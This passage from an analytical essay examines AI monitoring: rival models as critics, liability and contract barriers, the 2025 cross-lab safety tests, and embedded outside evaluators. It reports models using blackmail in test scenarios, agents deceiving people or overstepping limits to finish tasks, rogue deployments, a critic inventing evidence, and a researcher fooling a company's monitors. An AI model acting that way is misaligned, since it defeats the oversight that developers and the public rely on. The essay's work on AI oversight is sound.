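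Some of these faults are easy to fix. In a system that imitates a software company, an agent could end a discussion before the "CEO" agent had agreed, and giving the CEO the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. But Cemri and colleagues think reliable systems will often need more fundamental redesign. The systems they studied ran on older models such as GPT-4o, and the failure rates don't show whether a single agent would have done better.

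*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving each the same computing budget. On average the teams did 0.3% worse, but results varied by task and kind of team. One kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where its members could research filings and news separately. Another did 70% worse at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before.

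The most robust finding is that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. Once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding others tends to lower performance. Stronger models pass that level on more tasks, so as models improve, there should be less reason to add agents just for accuracy.

The paper reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, but this figure is easy to misread because it is based on the extra work in each run's records. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. Teams whose members or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, which is encouraging for designs that use AI critics.

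Mixing models gave less encouraging results. Among 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing test, those with a central coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, which Kim, Gu and colleagues attributed mostly to the stronger member. The test was preliminary and measured how well teams find information, which may be a poor guide to how well they notice misconduct.

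Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason why teams struggle on a fixed budget. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* a message that summarises *C* for another agent. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. In their experiments on questions that take several steps, a single agent did as well as or better than every kind of team, including debate, at all but the smallest budget. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long or confusing context.

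This argument against using a rival's critic is weaker than it looks. The inequality assumes that the message depends only on *C*, but a critic from another company also draws on its own training. The critic can also see everything the agent saw, if the developer allows it. And a developer can buy critics without reducing its agents' budget, whereas both studies of fixed budgets reduced it.

Discussion can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In one ChatEval run on school mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with the final one in 371 cases. Thirty-six answers went from right to wrong and only six from wrong to right. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents estimating a probability suppressed a correct minority view by criticizing it. The developer can avoid much of this by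 letting critics flag or delay an action but not rewrite it.

A rival's critic also has a different owner and keeps its information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that this worsens some of the failures Cemri and colleagues described, such as not asking for clarification, and adds new ones, such as never discovering what another agent can do. Other failures disappear, because agents with separate records have no shared conversation history to lose.

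### Products that already use a rival's critic

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, sells a coding agent with a critic called Rubber Duck. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic deliberately runs on a different model from the agent it reviews. GPT already reviewed Claude's work, and in May 2026 GitHub announced that Claude could also review GPT's (GitHub, 2026).

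In GitHub's own tests, adding the critic to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. If Sonnet alone completed 50 tasks and Opus 60, Sonnet with the critic would complete about 57. The benefit is large, but the figure doesn't show how much of it came from using a different company's model and how much from having any second review.

Microsoft added a feature called Critique to its research agent in March 2026. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that the agent scored 7 points, or 13.88%, higher than Perplexity's research product. Because this compares two companies' products, it doesn't show how much Critique contributed.

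In both products the critic helps the agent do better work, and nobody rewards it for exposing the agent. But the products show that companies will use rival models on the same task when customers benefit.

### Secrets, contracts and competition law

Before a Microsoft customer can use Critique, an administrator must allow Anthropic's models. Microsoft describes Anthropic as a "subprocessor", a subcontractor that handles customers' data. Many firms can accept that, but a leading AI developer has more to lose because its agents' records may include the code and results behind its next model. The developer could remove these before giving the records to the critic, but if an agent were sabotaging an experiment, the sabotage would be in the material removed.

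The rival could instead install its critic on the developer's computers. But then the rival would bear the risk, because the developer would hold the critic's weights and might copy them.

An open-weight critic avoids both problems. The developer can run it on its own machines without sending any data out, and theft isn't a concern because the weights are already public. Such a critic would probably be weaker than the best closed models, but that matters less if its blind spots differ from the agent's. The developer would still need to check the licence and test the model for hidden faults.

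For closed models, the supplier's terms are another obstacle. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement bars business customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with an exception for some in-house classifiers. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms bar customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model without its approval. A developer might therefore be allowed to use a rival's model as a critic to flag a bad payment, but it couldn't train its own next model on the critic's verdicts. Under Anthropic's wording, it might not even be allowed to have Claude review the code for that next model. Two companies could negotiate an exception to these standard terms, but a supplier has little commercial reason to help a competitor improve its agents.

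Competition law is a smaller obstacle to buying a critic than to agreeing on a slower pace of development. Companies often buy from competitors. Legal problems arise if the critic's owner learns its customer's future prices, release dates or unreleased capabilities. The European Commission warned in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that exchanging commercially sensitive information can itself break the law. In the United States, the two federal competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies to rely more on court decisions and their own lawyers.

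The developer can reduce this risk by having the critic report only to the developer's staff. But then the rival won't learn about the agent's faults, so it can't warn anyone if the developer ignores them.

### Whose duty it is

Recent laws give developers strong reasons to work on their own models. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A provider that fails to do so can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

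California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

None of these laws prohibits using a rival's critic. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and that description could include a critic. But a developer can't transfer its duty to the critic's owner, so the regulator will still hold the developer responsible if the critic misses a fault. The developer may therefore prefer a monitor that it can inspect, retrain and explain in court.

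Critics also create records that could be used against the company in court. At the false alarm rate from the earlier example, five critics reviewing a million tasks a day would produce about 226,000 mistaken flags. After an accident, a lawyer could probably find one that looked like a warning the company had ignored. A company with no critics has fewer such records, and may have fewer incidents to report because it hasn't noticed them. A law could counter this by treating a well-run system of critics as evidence of care.

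These laws also do little to make companies watch each other. Even if OpenAI could find a fault in Google's agents at little expense, OpenAI would pay for the search, while most of the benefit would go to Google and the public.

### Making competitors share the bill

Shared residual liability would give companies a reason to look. Under this proposal by Friedman, if an AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, other AI companies cover the rest. The proposal borrows from the associations that protect policyholders in US states when an insurer fails. It addresses the problem that a company can't lose more than it has. If a company could pay at most $50 billion, a $500 billion disaster would be no worse for its owners than a $50 billion one.

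Suppose a critic would reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion shortfall at one company from 0.5% to 0.4%. That would save the other companies $100 million a year on average. Four companies with equal shares would each save $25 million. If the critic costs $40 million, no single company would pay for it, although together they should be willing to.

Friedman suggests that companies could form mutual insurers, as many large US law firms have done. A mutual could buy the critic and divide the cost among its members. It could also offer better cover to members that meet stricter safety standards, which might include giving the critic access to their agents. This matters because liability gives a company a reason to inspect its competitor's agents but no right to do so.

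Friedman suggests dividing the bill according to each company's riskiness, measured by factors such as computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. On those measures, a company with five excellent critics would owe the same share as an otherwise identical company with none, or slightly more if the formula counted the computing used to run the critics. The mutual would therefore have to reward careful monitoring through its prices.

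Sharing the cost could make each company more careless, but Friedman argues that it would also give competitors more reason to watch each other. That seems plausible with five large companies that know each other's work, but with fifty, each company's share would be so small that it might leave the monitoring to others.

### Poor incentives or poor designs?

These designs may not work well enough, which would be a simpler reason for developers to turn them down. Teams of agents often do no better than one agent, critics raise false alarms, and the short record of debate training includes a critic that invents evidence. When Anthropic tested several AI judges for grading its research agents, one judge with one prompt was more consistent and agreed more closely with people. In the earlier example, even a developer that bore the full cost of every fault would have been right to refuse a third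 critic.

GitHub's success with critics suggests that a competitive design can benefit a single company. GitHub was willing to combine rival models, and its customers notice quickly when code improves. Misconduct is much rarer than bad code, and its victims may be outsiders, so a safety critic could work well and still bring its developer almost no benefit.

Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

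| Evidence | If incentives or access are the obstacle | If the designs are inferior |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught when a rival's critic and a better in-house monitor cost the same | The rival's critic catches more, and developers still refuse it | The in-house monitor catches as many or more |
| Adoption after a change in liability or contract terms | It rises, with no change in the technology | It hardly changes |
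| Use of competing critics built from a developer's own models | Common, because no secrets have to leave the company | Rare |

The last kind is partly visible already. OpenAI has one of its models review its coding agents, but the two don't compete for a reward. OpenAI could set up such a contest without asking anyone else. That it hasn't suggests doubts about the design itself, although a company that suffers little from its agents' mistakes would also have little reason to try. Secrecy and contracts more easily explain why companies don't use rivals' models as critics, because those obstacles apply even to a critic that works.

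The comparison at equal cost would be the most informative, and a developer could start by running an open-weight critic on its own computers. The developer would plant faults in its agents' work, give the critic and the in-house monitor the same budget, and count the faults that only one of them found. If the critic found very few that the monitor had missed, the developer would have a good reason not to buy it. A company whose critic found many might prefer not to publish the result, because it would show how much the company's own monitor had missed.

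## Rival developers testing each other's models, and outside evaluators

A developer has little reason to publish what its own monitor missed, so outsiders are more likely to provide that evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and both have since let outside evaluators examine models and records that they would be unlikely to show a competitor. These arrangements are the closest that leading developers have come to a competitive design, but in most of them people do the checking, and no AI system is rewarded for exposing another.

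### Two rivals swap tests

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its own safety tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI ran its own on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both tested public models through the ordinary customer API. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models, because the filters would have blocked the tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of Claude did most of Anthropic's testing. It invented users and situations, then held thousands of long conversations that probed for flattery, help with crime, whistleblowing and self-preservation. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model they tested.

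Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned", but all of them behaved worryingly in some simulated situations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with serious crimes, such as planning terrorist attacks, often after nothing more than a direct request. Overall, o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, and it was the only model without a noticeable tendency to flatter. But in a fictional scenario adapted for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

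OpenAI (2025) found the Claude models very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On hard factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, and many of the answers they gave were wrong. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers. In tests of scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best.

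Both companies warned against precise comparisons, with good reason. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of conversations. In a test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often, but the software didn't preserve the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models from one turn to the next. In OpenAI's tests of how models handle conflicting instructions, Claude had an advantage because the testers had developed their attacks against OpenAI's own models.

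Using Claude as the judge also risked bias, since Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove that bias. Still, Claude often rated o3 as highly as Anthropic's models, so favouritism, if there was any, didn't decide the overall result.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings on 27 August, after OpenAI had released GPT-5. OpenAI said it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. It had an obvious motive to say this, but if it's true, Anthropic's tests revealed few problems that OpenAI didn't already know about. OpenAI did find Anthropic's stranger scenarios useful, including the ones about whistleblowing.

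TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* called the exercise a rare collaboration at a time of fierce competition. OpenAI thought more standard testing software would make future rounds easier. Anthropic expected joint exercises to be "a small part" of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. It preferred to publish its tests for others to use. Anthropic has since handed development of Petri, its tool for testing how models behave, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that other companies will see the results as neutral. A developer can use such a tool on a rival's public model without arranging an exchange, but it can't test the models the rival keeps private. The companies have turned to outside organisations to examine those.

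### One evaluator for four developers

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit METR test their most capable internal models and see confidential information about how the companies used them. METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the main concern was a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission.

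METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It didn't think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. But it expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. (OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July.) On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

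A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Monitors can usually read an AI agent's reasoning, so METR thinks the same trick would be very hard for current models. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitors and had found new weaknesses there too.

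Each company in the Frontier Risk Report received a private report and decided which parts of its confidential evidence METR could disclose. According to secureainow's newsletter post *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the companies had no right to approve the final report. METR's main conclusions cover the four companies' agents in general and don't rank the companies, which probably made them more willing to take part.

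METR thinks periodic checks of a whole company are more promising than the usual check of one model at its release. That seems right, because a model can do a lot of work inside a company before any customer can use it.

### A clause that six rivals could sign

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, as Amodei's essay on pacing proposed, and Altman promised OpenAI's evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices.

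CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists what the companies and the government still had to settle, including who would fund the evaluators, how much the evaluators could see and whom they would report to. A company could probably satisfy the clause by using either a consultancy it pays or a charity that takes no money, and by giving the evaluator either a short visit or a permanent office. The weak wording helps explain why six competitors could sign, because each can choose its own auditor and none has to give a rival anything.

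### Who pays, and who can publish

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

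An evaluator has more to lose from a harsh report if it also does other work for the developer. Suppose it earns 5 a year from assessing the developer and 50 from the other work. If an honest but harsh report brings a 20% chance of losing the other work, the report costs the evaluator 10 on average, twice the assessment fee. An evaluator with no other work for the developer can lose at most 5.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It wouldn't lose a fee by publishing a harsh report, but doing so still carries some risk because METR needs a company's permission to return.

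In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
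| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

At levels 2 and 3, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR is at level 3. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at level 1. Reuters had reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared leaking trade secrets, so METR's terms look like a concession.

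Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

Evaluators with a right to publish may still be unable to publish all their evidence. In November METR finished a separate 11-week study of Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's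 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would also show others how to speed up.

McCandlish's second reason is serious and comes directly from the race between developers. It also means the public has to trust METR on one of the questions where outside evidence is most valuable.

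### What OpenAI's assessors can see

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
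| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Chooses its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms for Apollo are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

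These terms fall well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx also said that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. The blogger thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

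Staff may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. Earlier in the autumn OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

Weak access was a problem before these agreements. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, and that a European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Anthropic's terms for METR are specific, so other evaluators can at least ask for the same.

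### How much adoption this amounts to

| | 2025 exchange | Frontier Risk Report | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who competes? | Two companies, but their models gain nothing | Nobody | Nobody, except perhaps evaluators seeking access |
| Who judges? | Each company's staff and models | METR | The evaluator, within an agreed scope |
| What stops collusion? | Very little | METR takes no payment | Publication rights and, in some cases, separate funding |
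| Who must agree? | Both companies | METR and each developer | One developer and its evaluator |
| Degree of adoption | Research | Research | Mostly research |

When two rival developers test each other's models, collusion would mean going easy on each other. Each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Both reports contain unflattering findings, so there is no sign that either company held back much.

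Goodfire's work could reach the second degree, training, because its researchers will help OpenAI find and fix faults in training runs. Goodfire's project is also the least independent of the four. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If METR's place inside Anthropic lasts, it could become something like routine monitoring, although six people can't watch a company's agents day to day. OpenAI describes its assessments as "complementing" its safety cases, and none of this work is the main ground for calling a system safe.

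A developer would adopt a competitive design much more fully if it had a competitor's model monitor its agents every day. But OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models in the monitors they have disclosed, and GitHub and Microsoft use rival models as critics to improve customers' code and research. Developers keep much of their monitoring secret, so one could be using a competitor's model privately.

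### Why inspectors are easier to accept

A developer and an inspector can agree in advance on what the inspector will see. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. A critic that checks every agent's work can't be limited in this way. METR also has no competing model to sell, so a developer risks less by showing a secret to METR than by showing it to Google.

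An inspection report arrives weeks or months later, and the developer decides whether to fix the problem, dispute it or ignore it. A critic with the power to delay an agent's work would act at once but would sometimes be wrong.

Developers also don't have to design a reward for the evaluators. METR's researchers already have professional reasons to find real faults and not invent any, whereas the critic in Google DeepMind's debate training needs a reward designed to make it do so.

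The price of inspection is delay. Suppose an agent starts to misbehave once a day, and inspectors who would certainly notice come every six months. On average, the misbehaviour goes on for three months. A poor critic that independently catches 5% of incidents has about an even chance of catching at least one within two weeks, since

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

If the critic cannot detect that kind of misbehaviour, the company will still need the inspectors.

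Inspectors also increasingly lack the time to do all the reading themselves. In the Hugging Face investigation, they had to leave most of it to OpenAI's own model. Evaluators could instead use models from several companies. A developer might accept this more readily from a nonprofit than from a competitor, especially if the models were open-weight and ran on the developer's own machines.
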